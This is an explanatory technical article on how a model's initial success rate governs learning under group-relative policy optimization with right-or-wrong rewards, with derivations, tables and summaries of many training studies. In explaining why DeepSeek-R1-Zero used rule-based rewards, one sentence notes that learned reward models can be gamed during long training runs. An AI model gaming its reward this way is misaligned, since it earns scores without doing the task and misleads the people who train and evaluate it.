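# Why a model's initial accuracy decides whether group-relative policy optimization learns from right-or-wrong rewards

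## How group-relative policy optimization learns from right and wrong answers

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains a language model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. Unlike older methods, GRPO samples several answers to the same question and scores each one relative to the rest. It became widely used in mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer, and Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* describes it as the most common choice for training open reasoning models.

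GRPO's results are very uneven. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the Chinese company DeepSeek applied GRPO to its 671-billion-parameter base model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME.

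The paper attributes this to the small models' limited capacity, because they started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. That is probably part of the reason, but size alone can't explain it, because the same paper describes a 7-billion-parameter model that did learn. After about 10,000 training steps, a version of Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. Because Qwen2-Math-7B is specialised in mathematics, it presumably starts out getting more of its training questions right.

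*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) compares two models trained on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, with four answers per question and 200 training steps. Qwen3.5-9B gained 48.3 percentage points, while the smaller Qwen3.5-2B gained nothing. The smaller model started at 17.4% accuracy, but on most questions it almost never produced a correct answer. The experiment used a variant of GRPO that still produces an update when every sampled answer is wrong, so standard GRPO would have had even less to learn from. The paper presents these runs as exploratory, and the models differ in size as well as initial accuracy, so the comparison doesn't establish that initial accuracy caused the difference. The results are consistent with what the arithmetic of a single training step predicts.

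### The model, the checker and the success rate

The policy model is the language model being trained. It defines a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a weighted list of options, so the same prompt can give different answers. A rollout is one complete answer sampled during training. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are across options for the next token. When entropy is low, rollouts for the same prompt are nearly identical, so they tend to be all right or all wrong.

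A checker then marks each rollout. It compares the final answer with a reference answer for mathematics and runs tests for code. Guo and colleagues collected 26,000 mathematics questions and left out proofs, which are hard to check automatically. A binary reward is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 otherwise. The working earns no credit, so a solution that is correct until a late slip gets 0, while a lucky guess gets 1.

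The success rate, p, is the probability that one rollout on a given prompt is correct. It depends on the checker as well as the prompt. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) points out that two scorers can grade the same answer differently, which leads to different measured gains for the same trained model. Initial accuracy is the success rate before GRPO begins, averaged over a set of prompts.

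Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The finished DeepSeek-R1 model had a pass@1 of 79.8% on the 2024 AIME and a pass@64 of 90.0%, so it could solve some problems that it usually got wrong. Much of the improvement from GRPO comes on problems like these. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, and concluded that GRPO trains a model to reliably solve problems that the base model (the model before this training) solves only occasionally.

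The main alternative to GRPO is supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to reproduce, token by token, example answers supplied by its trainers. Those answers are expensive to obtain, but the model can learn from solutions it would never have found alone. GRPO needs only questions and a checker, but it can only reinforce answers the model actually samples. A short phase of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO is called a supervised warm-up. DeepSeek's first GRPO model had already trained on 776,000 worked examples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model that went from 15.6% to 77.9%, had no supervised warm-up because DeepSeek hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what it explored.

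### What GRPO replaced

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO as a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO) that needs fewer computing resources. PPO was then the standard reinforcement-learning method for language models. It trains a second network, called the value network or critic, alongside the policy model. The critic predicts an answer's eventual reward, and PPO reinforces the answer roughly according to how far its actual reward exceeds that prediction.

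The critic is usually about as large as the policy model, so it uses a lot of memory. It is also hard to train well because it has to make a prediction at every token, while the reward normally arrives only at the last one. Shao and colleagues dropped the critic and instead sampled 64 answers to each question, comparing each answer's reward with the group's average. Their 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K.

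It is less clear whether GRPO also learns better than PPO. In a later test on MATH, Guo and colleagues found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. The stronger argument for GRPO is therefore that it uses less memory and takes less effort to tune.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) took its rewards from a learned reward model, a network that outputs a score, and these scores almost never tie exactly. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-R1-Zero instead used fixed rules, mainly a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, because learned reward models can be gamed in long training runs. The GRPO formula stayed the same, but with rewards of only 1 or 0, answers tie very often.

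### One training step

For a single prompt, a step goes like this:

1. The policy model samples a group of G rollouts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used G = 16, and groups of eight are common in smaller experiments.
2. The checker gives each rollout i a reward rᵢ.
3. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, Aᵢ, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation:

   Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

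4. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of rollouts with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. When a solution is wrong, the update pushes down the probability of the whole text, including the correct lines, because the method doesn't locate the error. It therefore takes many samples to distinguish the tokens associated with success.

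The full objective adds two safeguards. For each rollout, training maximises

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β·KL

averaged over the group. Here ρᵢ is the probability of the rollout under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. It starts at 1. Clipping removes the incentive to push ρᵢ further once it leaves a band of width ε on either side, so one batch of samples can't drag the model too far. (*DeepSeekMath* applies this token by token, *DeepSeek-R1* to the whole answer.)

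The last term is the KL penalty, an optional term that discourages the policy model from moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself. Its strength, β, is 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and zero in many recent experiments. The rewards appear in the expression only in Aᵢ.

### A group of eight with two correct answers

Suppose the policy model answers a question eight times and the checker accepts two of the answers. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, and their mean is 2/8 = 0.25.

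For the standard deviation, take each reward's distance from the mean, square it, average the squares and take the root. The two correct answers lie 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the average square is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625)/8 = 0.1875, and its root is 0.433. The advantages follow:

- each correct answer: (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73
- each wrong answer: (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58

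The two correct answers each get a strong push up, and the six wrong ones each get a weaker push down. The total pushes balance (2 × 1.73 ≈ 6 × 0.58) because deviations from a mean always add up to zero.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) simplifies the advantage of a correct answer to the square root of the ratio of wrong to right answers in its group, which here is √(6/2) = √3 ≈ 1.73. A correct answer therefore counts for more when it is rare in its group, but finding how the size of the whole update depends on the success rate takes a longer calculation.

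These figures may vary slightly between software packages, with no important effect, because some divide the sum of squares by G − 1 instead of G, the convention in *SEVA* (2026), a paper on training a model to verify facts. The standard deviation is then 0.463 and the advantages are +1.62 and −0.54.

The scale of the rewards doesn't matter either. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* scores wrong answers −1 instead of 0 and gets the same advantages. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (2026) states more generally that adding a constant to every reward in the group, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, leaves the advantages unchanged. If all eight answers also earn a bonus point for correct formatting, the bonus cancels out because GRPO responds only to differences within the group.

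### When all eight answers get the same mark

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward and the mean are 0, so each answer's distance from the mean is also 0. The standard deviation is 0 too, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every answer's advantage is then exactly 0.

If all eight answers are right instead, every reward is 1 and the mean is 1. Each distance from the mean is 1 − 1 = 0, so the update uses the same zero advantages as when all eight are wrong.

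*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves in general that, with binary rewards, the reward-driven part of the update is zero when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, and that only a group with at least one right and one wrong answer produces advantages of opposite sign. The zeros come from subtracting the group's mean reward, so they also occur in Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division by the standard deviation.

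When every reward in a run is zero, the code that extracts the final answer from the text may have a bug. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's handbook, lists that extractor among the first things to inspect, along with the variance within groups. But a checker that works perfectly also gives eight zeros when all eight answers are wrong. Those zeros carry information about how the model is doing on that question, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. PPO would keep some of it. If its critic had predicted a 30% chance of success, all eight failures would fall short of the prediction, and PPO would lower the probability of all eight.

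He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tested whether the rewards discarded when a group's answers are all right or all wrong could be useful for training. They added invented rewards when calculating the mean and standard deviation for these groups, so that the real rewards no longer equalled the average. Applying this only to all-wrong groups raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH problems from 58.6% to 63.2%, averaged over five runs. Applying it only to all-right groups raised accuracy to 60.8%. Both kinds of group seem to have contained useful information, with more in the all-wrong groups.

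A group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no reward-driven update, but the model can still change. If the KL penalty is switched on, it still pulls the model towards the reference model. Each training step also covers many prompts, 32 of them for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and they all adjust the same weights. The model can therefore get better at a question whose own groups are unanimous if what it learns from mixed groups on other questions carries over. When nearly every group is all wrong, the model has few mixed groups to learn from, so little can carry over.

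When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, every answer gets an advantage of zero. If they are all right, computation is wasted on a question the model can already answer. The model still needs to learn the questions it gets all wrong, but those groups contain no correct answer to reinforce. Some later methods discard both kinds of group and sample more prompts, a technique known as dynamic sampling, but this only helps if some prompts in the training set produce a mix of right and wrong answers.

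Unanimous groups, whose answers are all right or all wrong, are common in practice. He et al. trained six models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 500 problems of intermediate difficulty, chosen to produce a mix of right and wrong answers. With eight answers per group, between 28% and 45% of groups were still unanimous. The share was highest for the smallest model and lowest for the largest. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 40% of groups were unanimous (24.8% all wrong and 15.2% all right).

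## How the success rate sets the size of the update

He and colleagues counted unanimous groups during training. For a single prompt, the expected share follows from just the success rate p and the group size G. The policy model samples each rollout independently, so the chance that all G are correct is pᴳ and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)ᴳ. A group is therefore unanimous with probability

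pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

and mixed the rest of the time. The table gives the share of mixed groups for groups of eight, and for the group sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Zero (16) and *DeepSeekMath* (64).

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.05 | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

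Swapping p and 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged, so a prompt that the model gets right 99% of the time produces as few mixed groups as one it gets right 1% of the time.

When p is far below 1/G, the chance of a mixed group is roughly G times p. With p = 0.001 and groups of eight, about one group in 125 is mixed. If a training run visits such a prompt three times, the chance of getting at least one mixed group is about 2%.

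The formula also explains the rule of thumb that GRPO learns best from prompts with success rates between 0.2 and 0.8. *DRIFT* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives this range by requiring at least 80% of groups of eight to be mixed. Solving 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸ = 0.8 gives limits of 0.18 and 0.82, which the paper rounds inwards. The 80% threshold is a choice, and the range also depends on the group size. The same threshold gives a lower limit of about 0.1 for groups of 16 and 0.025 for groups of 64. The share of mixed groups falls gradually below 0.2, and a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 still produces a mixed group of eight more than half the time.

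In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) checked the formula against a model's recorded answers. They used Big-Math, which has 215,608 mathematics problems and the results of 64 attempts at each by Llama-3.1-8B. From the measured success rates, the formula predicts that 44% of groups of eight answers would be all correct or all wrong. Drawing groups of eight from the recorded attempts gave 43%. For groups of 64, the prediction falls to 17%. It can't fall below 11.2% for any group size, because the model got that share of problems right every time or wrong every time. Some of the problems it never solved probably have a success rate slightly above zero, too low to show up in 64 attempts.

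### What a mixed group contributes

The update for one prompt depends on each rollout's advantage and on its score, sᵢ. The score is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability with respect to the model's weights. It points in the direction that raises the rollout's probability fastest. At the first step on fresh samples, clipping has no effect yet. Leaving out the KL penalty, the update is the average of advantage times score:

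g = (A₁s₁ + … + A_G s_G) / G

The simplest case is Dr. GRPO, where the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean reward. The update is then the covariance between rewards and scores within the group. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its length is at most the standard deviation of the rewards times the spread of the scores. If the rewards hardly vary, the update is small unless the scores vary enormously.

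A single binary reward has variance p(1 − p). The average variance within a group is

p(1 − p)(1 − 1/G)

where the last factor appears because rewards lie slightly closer to their own group's mean than to p. With groups of eight, the average variance is 0.219 at p = 0.5 and 0.0087 at p = 0.01, which is 25 times smaller. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, this time to the average over many groups, limits the expected length of the update to √(p(1 − p)) times the typical length of a score. If scores are equally long on both prompts, this ceiling is five times lower at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5.

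A ceiling doesn't determine the actual size, but Bay and Yearick prove an exact formula for GRPO. Suppose k of the G rollouts are correct and the group is mixed. The standard deviation of the rewards is σ = √(k(G − k))/G, and the update is

g = σ × (s̄₊ − s̄₋)

where s̄₊ is the mean score of the correct rollouts and s̄₋ the mean score of the wrong ones.

Each correct rollout has the advantage (G − k)/(Gσ), and each wrong one has −k/(Gσ). The k correct rollouts therefore add k(G − k)/(Gσ) times s̄₊ to the sum, and the G − k wrong ones add −k(G − k)/(Gσ) times s̄₋. Dividing the sum by G gives k(G − k)/(G²σ) times (s̄₊ − s̄₋). Since k(G − k)/G² is σ², the coefficient simplifies to σ.

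The factor σ scales the update, while the difference between the mean scores sets its direction and also affects its size. With eight answers, σ is 0.331 if one is correct, 0.433 if two are correct, as in the earlier example, and 0.5 if four are correct. One correct answer therefore gives about two-thirds of the factor for an even split, and no correct answers give a factor of zero. Dr. GRPO uses σ² instead, so one correct answer gives 44% of the factor for an even split.

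### A weak gradient and a missed success

Two obstacles make very hard prompts slow to learn, and one of them would remain even if the trainer could sample an unlimited number of answers.

The gradient of p is the average of reward times score over all possible rollouts. Wrong answers have a reward of 0, so this average equals p times S₊, the expected score of a correct answer. Scores average to zero over all rollouts, because the probabilities always add up to 1. If S₋ is the expected score of a wrong answer, this means that pS₊ + (1 − p)S₋ = 0. Combining the two facts gives

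gradient of p = p(1 − p)(S₊ − S₋)

This is the true gradient, with no sampling error, and it shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1 unless the score difference grows to compensate. (A 2023 theorem on vanishing gradients makes a similar point for rewards that aren't binary.)

A better baseline doesn't increase the expected gradient of p, because subtracting a fixed number from every reward changes that gradient by a multiple of the average score (the gradient of the log-probability), which is zero. PPO's critic can produce an update from eight wrong answers, but it too only changes how much individual updates vary around the expected gradient.

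The other obstacle is that a finite group often contains no success. In Dr. GRPO, the expected update is still exactly (1 − 1/G) times the true gradient, whatever the success rate, because the rare mixed groups make up for the unanimous ones. At p = 0.001 with groups of eight, about 124 groups in 125 contribute nothing, and the remaining one supplies the whole update. Larger groups make nonzero updates more frequent, but the average update stays as small as the true gradient.

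In *Goldilocks RL*, Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026) also treat unanimous groups and the shrinking gradient as two independent reasons to avoid prompts with very low or very high success rates.

### What dividing by the standard deviation changes

In a very large group, σ is close to √(p(1 − p)). GRPO divides by it, so the expected update becomes

√(p(1 − p)) × (S₊ − S₋)

instead of p(1 − p) times the same difference. At p = 0.01, the factor rises from 0.0099 to 0.0995. A higher learning rate could also make every update bigger, so the more useful comparison is between prompts. The table gives the expected factor as a percentage of its value at p = 0.5.

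| Success rate p | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 4.0% | 20% | 5.6% |
| 0.05 | 19% | 44% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 60% | 45% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With very large groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards clearly widens the useful range of success rates. In Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, the factor that scales the update is at least half its maximum for success rates between about 0.15 and 0.85. For GRPO, that range is 0.07 to 0.93 with very large groups, but only 0.11 to 0.89 with groups of eight.

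Dividing by the standard deviation also changes what training maximises. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that GRPO with large groups maximises the average of 2 arcsin(√p) over the prompts, where p is the success rate on a prompt, whereas plain policy-gradient training maximises the average of p. The slope of 2 arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05 or 0.95. Raising the success rate by one percentage point therefore adds more than twice as much to GRPO's objective on a prompt at 5% as on one at 50%.

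Both objectives have the same maximum, a model that answers every prompt correctly every time. If the model is flexible enough to reach it, the division affects only the path training takes and how fast it gets there. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the arcsine objective to plain p.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) justifies dividing by σ in terms of step size. It proves that, in a simplified model, the gradient of p and its curvature are both at most a constant times p(1 − p). Where the curvature is low, a longer step is safe, and dividing by σ lengthens the step there. The paper's experiments support this only in part. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation beat both no division and division by a shared value. The gains appeared in the middle of training, when the prompts' variances had spread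 apart. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the results of the three methods weren't statistically distinguishable.

In *Restoring the Sweet Spot*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) make the stronger theoretical claim that normalization widens the useful range of p from a point at 0.5 to every value between 0 and 1. They start from a result by Bae and colleagues that the improvement available from a prompt is at least proportional to p(1 − p). After normalization, the leading term of this bound no longer depends on p. However, the bound is about the best policy available under a KL penalty, and training could take a very long time to reach that policy. Liu and colleagues also note that the gradient still shrinks with √(p(1 − p)).

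### Why small groups lose most of the benefit

When successes are rare, the last column of the table is much closer to Dr. GRPO than to the large-group limit. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the sampled group, and when every answer in that group is wrong, there are no differences in reward to amplify.

For p well below 1/G, the expected factor is easy to work out. Almost every mixed group has exactly one correct answer, which happens with probability of about Gp. The factor for such a group is σ = √(G − 1)/G. Multiplying the two gives

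p × √(G − 1)

so the expected signal is again linear in p, as it is without the division. With groups of eight at p = 0.01, this approximation gives 0.0265, and the exact average is 0.0258. The large-group formula would give 0.0995, almost four times as much.

Davis and Recht's exact formula for finite groups gives the same result. GRPO's expected update is the true gradient times a weight that depends on the success rate p. As p approaches 0, this weight approaches √(G − 1), or 2.65 for groups of eight, whereas in the large-group limit it would grow without bound.

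*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this because its formula covers only mixed groups. In those groups, GRPO's multiplier on the true gradient grows without bound near p = 0, even when the groups are small, in proportion to √(G − 1)/(Gp). The chance of getting a mixed group is about Gp, and multiplying the formula by that chance leaves √(G − 1), which does not depend on p. When a rare success does appear, the update is very large compared with the true gradient, which fits the spikes in gradient size that Wang and colleagues observed in ordinary GRPO training.

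Larger groups help, but with diminishing returns. Increasing the group size G from eight rollouts to 64 multiplies √(G − 1) by three, so eight times the sampling gives three times the expected signal on a very hard prompt.

Bay and Yearick calculate that the signal from a group of G rollouts reaches about 1 − 1/(8Gp(1 − p)) of its large-group limit, where p is the success rate. By their exact calculation, reaching 95% of the limit takes 11 rollouts at p = 0.5, 36 at p = 0.1 and 69 at p = 0.05. The approximation is inaccurate when successes are rare. For groups of eight at p = 0.01, it gives a negative share, but the true share is 26%.

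They also simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter and a starting success rate taken from Big-Math. With groups of eight, prompts with success rates below 0.1 or above 0.9 accounted for 17.0% of the total update under GRPO and 14.3% under Dr. GRPO. The large-group formulas, applied to the Big-Math success rates, give 24.7% and 13.9%. Small groups therefore removed most of GRPO's shift towards extreme prompts relative to Dr. GRPO.

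The shift that remained may still have mattered. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that started hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO. Part of that gap could reflect GRPO's longer steps, because σ is always at least twice σ².

### How long it takes to escape a low success rate

A small update also keeps the success rate low, so the next update is small too, and the effect of a bad start compounds over training. This is easy to calculate for a model with a single weight θ whose success rate is the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The score difference S₊ − S₋ is then exactly 1, and a small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times that amount.

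Without division, θ moves at a speed of p(1 − p), so p moves at (p(1 − p))². Adding up the time spent at each success rate, which means integrating 1/(p(1 − p))², gives the time to get from p to 0.5:

1/p − 1/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)

This is 108.2 for a start at 0.01 and 13.3 for a start at 0.1, so the lower start takes 8.1 times as long.

With division and very large groups, θ moves at √(p(1 − p)) and p moves at (p(1 − p))^(3/2). The time to reach 0.5 becomes

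2(1 − 2p)/√(p(1 − p))

which is 19.7 from 0.01 and 5.3 from 0.1, a ratio of 3.7. For groups of eight there is no such tidy formula, but integrating the exact expected update numerically gives a ratio of 6.8. The next table compares times within each method, with a start at 0.1 counted as 1.

| Starting success rate | Dr. GRPO | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
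| 0.01 | 8.1 | 3.7 | 6.8 |
| 0.001 | 76 | 12 | 61 |

If training from a success rate of 0.1 takes 100 steps, training from 0.001 would take about 6,100 steps with groups of eight. These are averages for an isolated prompt, and progress on easier prompts could shorten training considerably.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive the same equation for large-group GRPO. In their model, a success rate that starts at exactly 0 never changes, and any that starts above 0 eventually approaches 1.

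Their main subject is checkers that make mistakes, and their equations imply that the share of mixed groups is a poor guide to progress on hard prompts when the checker is unreliable. Suppose the true success rate is 0.01 and the checker also accepts 5% of wrong answers. The share of mixed groups of eight rises from 7.7% to 39%, but most of the accepted answers are wrong. The false acceptances also increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In the large-group limit, the true success rate then rises at only 40% of the speed it would have with a perfect checker.

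### Where training ends up

The escape-time model has no KL penalty, so every initial success rate above 0 leads to the same final success rate. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyzes training with a KL penalty as a series of rounds. In each round, the new policy is the one that maximizes the expected value of the current advantages minus a KL penalty of strength β.

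The log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), make the result easiest to read. If p_ref is the reference model's success rate on a prompt and pₙ is the success rate after round n, then

log-odds of pₙ = log-odds of p_ref + 1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1 − pₙ₋₁) + c))

where c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term comes from the gap between the advantages of a correct and a wrong answer, divided by β. It is always positive, so every round ends above the reference model's success rate. If the sequence settles, its limit also lies above p_ref and depends on it.

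With a very strong penalty of β = 5, a prompt whose success rate starts at 0.01 settles at about 0.03, one that starts at 0.1 settles at 0.16, and one that starts at 0.5 settles at 0.60. The recursion can have more than one limit, and it can also fail to converge, as Mroueh finds with the same penalty and a starting rate of 0.001.

Penalties used in practice are much weaker. At *DeepSeekMath*'s value of 0.04, the last term is always at least about 50, and the limit is practically 1 for any starting rate that a trainer could measure. The success rate stays at 0 only if it starts at exactly 0. The recursion therefore gives a reason the starting rate can affect the final result, but at ordinary settings the time needed to reach that result is likely to matter more.

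In Mroueh's experiment, one pass of GRPO over GSM8K's training questions, with groups of 16 and β = 0.1, raised the average success rate of the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on the test questions from 21% to 37.5%. At that setting, the recursion's limit is close to 100% for every question whose initial success rate is above zero. Mroueh attributes the gap between the measured rate and this limit to statistical and computational errors. The recursion assumes that each round finds the best policy exactly, but a real run takes small steps based on a few samples.

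Mroueh plotted individual test questions, and success rates barely changed on those with a measured starting rate of 0, as the theory predicts. But each starting rate was measured from 50 samples, and a question with a true success rate of 5% has about an 8% chance of producing 50 wrong answers. Some of these questions may therefore have been very hard for the model rather than impossible, and slow escape would explain their results equally well.

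### Equal success rates, unequal updates

Two prompts with the same success rate can produce very different updates because the score difference, S₊ − S₋, varies. This difference is the gradient of the log-odds of success, so it measures how easily a change in the weights shifts the odds. It is always 1 in the logistic model. In a language model, it depends on how the correct answers differ from the wrong ones, how long the answers are, and how certain the model is of each token. A token that the model was almost sure to write contributes almost nothing to the score, so low entropy can shrink the update even in a group with both right and wrong answers.

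Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that the size of the gradient is at most 2BT√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate, T is the maximum length of an answer, and B is a limit on the gradient from one token. But they caution that the square-root factor alone doesn't determine the gradient's size. For long answers, the bound can be so high that it rules out very little.

The optimizer also affects the size of the update. Many runs, including those of Wang and colleagues, use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. If the gradients from all prompts shrink together, AdamW can restore much of the step length, but it enlarges the noise along with the signal. It can't restore the balance between hard and easy prompts in the same batch, because it receives only their combined gradient.

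Mahrooghi and colleagues tested whether choosing questions by the spread of their rewards speeds up learning. They trained a small second model to predict the standard deviation of each question's rewards, then trained the main model mostly on questions with high predictions. On a dataset of more than 3 million mathematics problems, this beat ordinary GRPO for all five models they tried. Qwen2.5-7B reached 52.6% accuracy instead of 48.3%, and OLMo2-1B reached 20.0% instead of 16.0%. Both methods used the same number of GPUs.

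The same experiments included an earlier method that predicts each question's success rate and picks questions near a target rate. This method also favours intermediate difficulty, but it did worse than ordinary GRPO for four of the five models. The variance argument seems useful for choosing which questions to train on, but the benefit depends heavily on how a method estimates the variance and uses it.

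The formulas are also symmetric around a success rate of 0.5. Prompts with success rates of 0.01 and 0.99 have the same chance of producing a mixed group and the same factor in front of the score difference, and in the logistic model it takes as long to go from 0.5 to 0.99 as from 0.01 to 0.5. But training can raise the success rate by at most one percentage point on the prompt at 0.99, compared with 99 points on the prompt at 0.01.

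## Why average accuracy can mislead: Qwen3.5-9B on grade-school mathematics

The formulas so far describe one prompt with one success rate. A training run uses thousands of prompts, and papers usually report only the average accuracy over them. Applying the formulas to that average can badly underestimate how many groups will be unanimous, as it did in the main experiment of *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*.

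The paper trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K's 7,473 training questions for 200 steps, with a binary reward and seven random seeds. It then tested the trained models on 1,319 other questions using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Before training, the model scored 25.5%. With groups of four, GRPO raised the average to only 28.4%, and the best seed reached 30.6%. With groups of eight, the average was 81.7%, and even the worst seed reached 80.9%. (The paper calls this method DrGRPO, but its code divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes it ordinary GRPO.)

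If every question had a success rate of 25.5%, about 31% of groups of four answers would be unanimous, almost always with every answer wrong. The paper logged 800 groups from one run with groups of four, and 69% of them were unanimous. Every answer was right in 14.5% of the groups, compared with the 0.4% expected if every question had the same success rate. Some questions must have been easy for the model and others very hard. On average, each update had only 1.2 mixed groups for the model to learn from.

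### Why uneven success rates produce more unanimous groups

Take two prompts with success rates of 0.05 and 0.55, which average 0.3. With groups of four, the chances of a unanimous group are:

- at 0.05: 0.05⁴ + 0.95⁴ = 0.815
- at 0.55: 0.55⁴ + 0.45⁴ = 0.133

On average, a fraction 0.474 of the pair's groups are unanimous. For a single prompt with a success rate of 0.3, the fraction is 0.3⁴ + 0.7⁴ = 0.248, so the pair produces almost twice as many unanimous groups at the same average accuracy.

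Larger groups help the pair much less than they help the single prompt. With groups of eight, the share of unanimous groups falls to 6% for the single prompt but is still 34% for the pair, because the harder prompt's groups are unanimous 66% of the time. In the extreme case, a model always answers 30% of the prompts correctly and the rest incorrectly. Its average accuracy is also 0.3, but every group is unanimous at any group size.

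This follows from the shape of the formula. Plotted against p, the chance of a unanimous group is a U-shaped curve that equals 1 at both ends and is lowest at 0.5. Its second derivative, G(G − 1)(pᴳ⁻² + (1 − p)ᴳ⁻²), is positive everywhere, so the curve is convex. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average:

average of (pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ) ≥ p̄ᴳ + (1 − p̄)ᴳ

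where p̄ is the average success rate. The two sides are equal only if every prompt has the same success rate. For groups of two, the difference between them is exactly twice the variance of the success rates.

### The spread of difficulty in Big-Math

*Big-Math* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025) shows how big this effect can be. It collects 251,122 mathematics problems for reinforcement learning, including the ones Bay and Yearick used to check the formula. Llama-3.1-8B attempted each problem in that subset 64 times. It solved 4.0% of them in none of its attempts and 7.2% in all of them, and its success rates on the rest were spread widely in between.

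The next table gives the share of unanimous groups that Bay and Yearick's formula predicts for these problems. The last column shows the success rate that would produce the same share if every problem were equally hard.

| Group size | Unanimous groups | Equivalent single success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 44% | 0.10 |
| 16 | 32% | 0.07 |
| 32 | 23% | 0.04 |
| 64 | 17% | 0.03 |

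No single success rate fits the whole table. As groups get larger, problems of medium difficulty stop producing unanimous groups, so the remaining unanimous groups come from very easy and very hard problems.

These figures probably understate the problem for a less carefully chosen dataset. For most of their sources, Albalak and colleagues kept a problem only if Llama-3.1-8B or Llama-3.1-405B solved it at least once. This filter was mainly meant to remove problems with wrong reference answers, but it also removed problems that were too hard. The success rates also come from one model before any training, so they would differ for Qwen3.5-9B.

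### Checking the reported 90%

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* reports a much more extreme spread for Qwen3.5-9B itself. At the start of a run with groups of two, it reports a success rate of 0 on 57.5% of prompts and 1 on 22.5%, with a mean of 0.325 across all prompts. It calculates from these rates that both answers are right or both are wrong in 90% of groups, compared with 56% if every prompt had the mean rate.

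These look like success rates estimated from two answers per prompt. Such an estimate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the remaining 20% of prompts would be at 0.5. The mean would then be 0.225 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.325, which matches the paper exactly. With the same estimates, the formula gives 0.575 + 0.225 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, which also matches.

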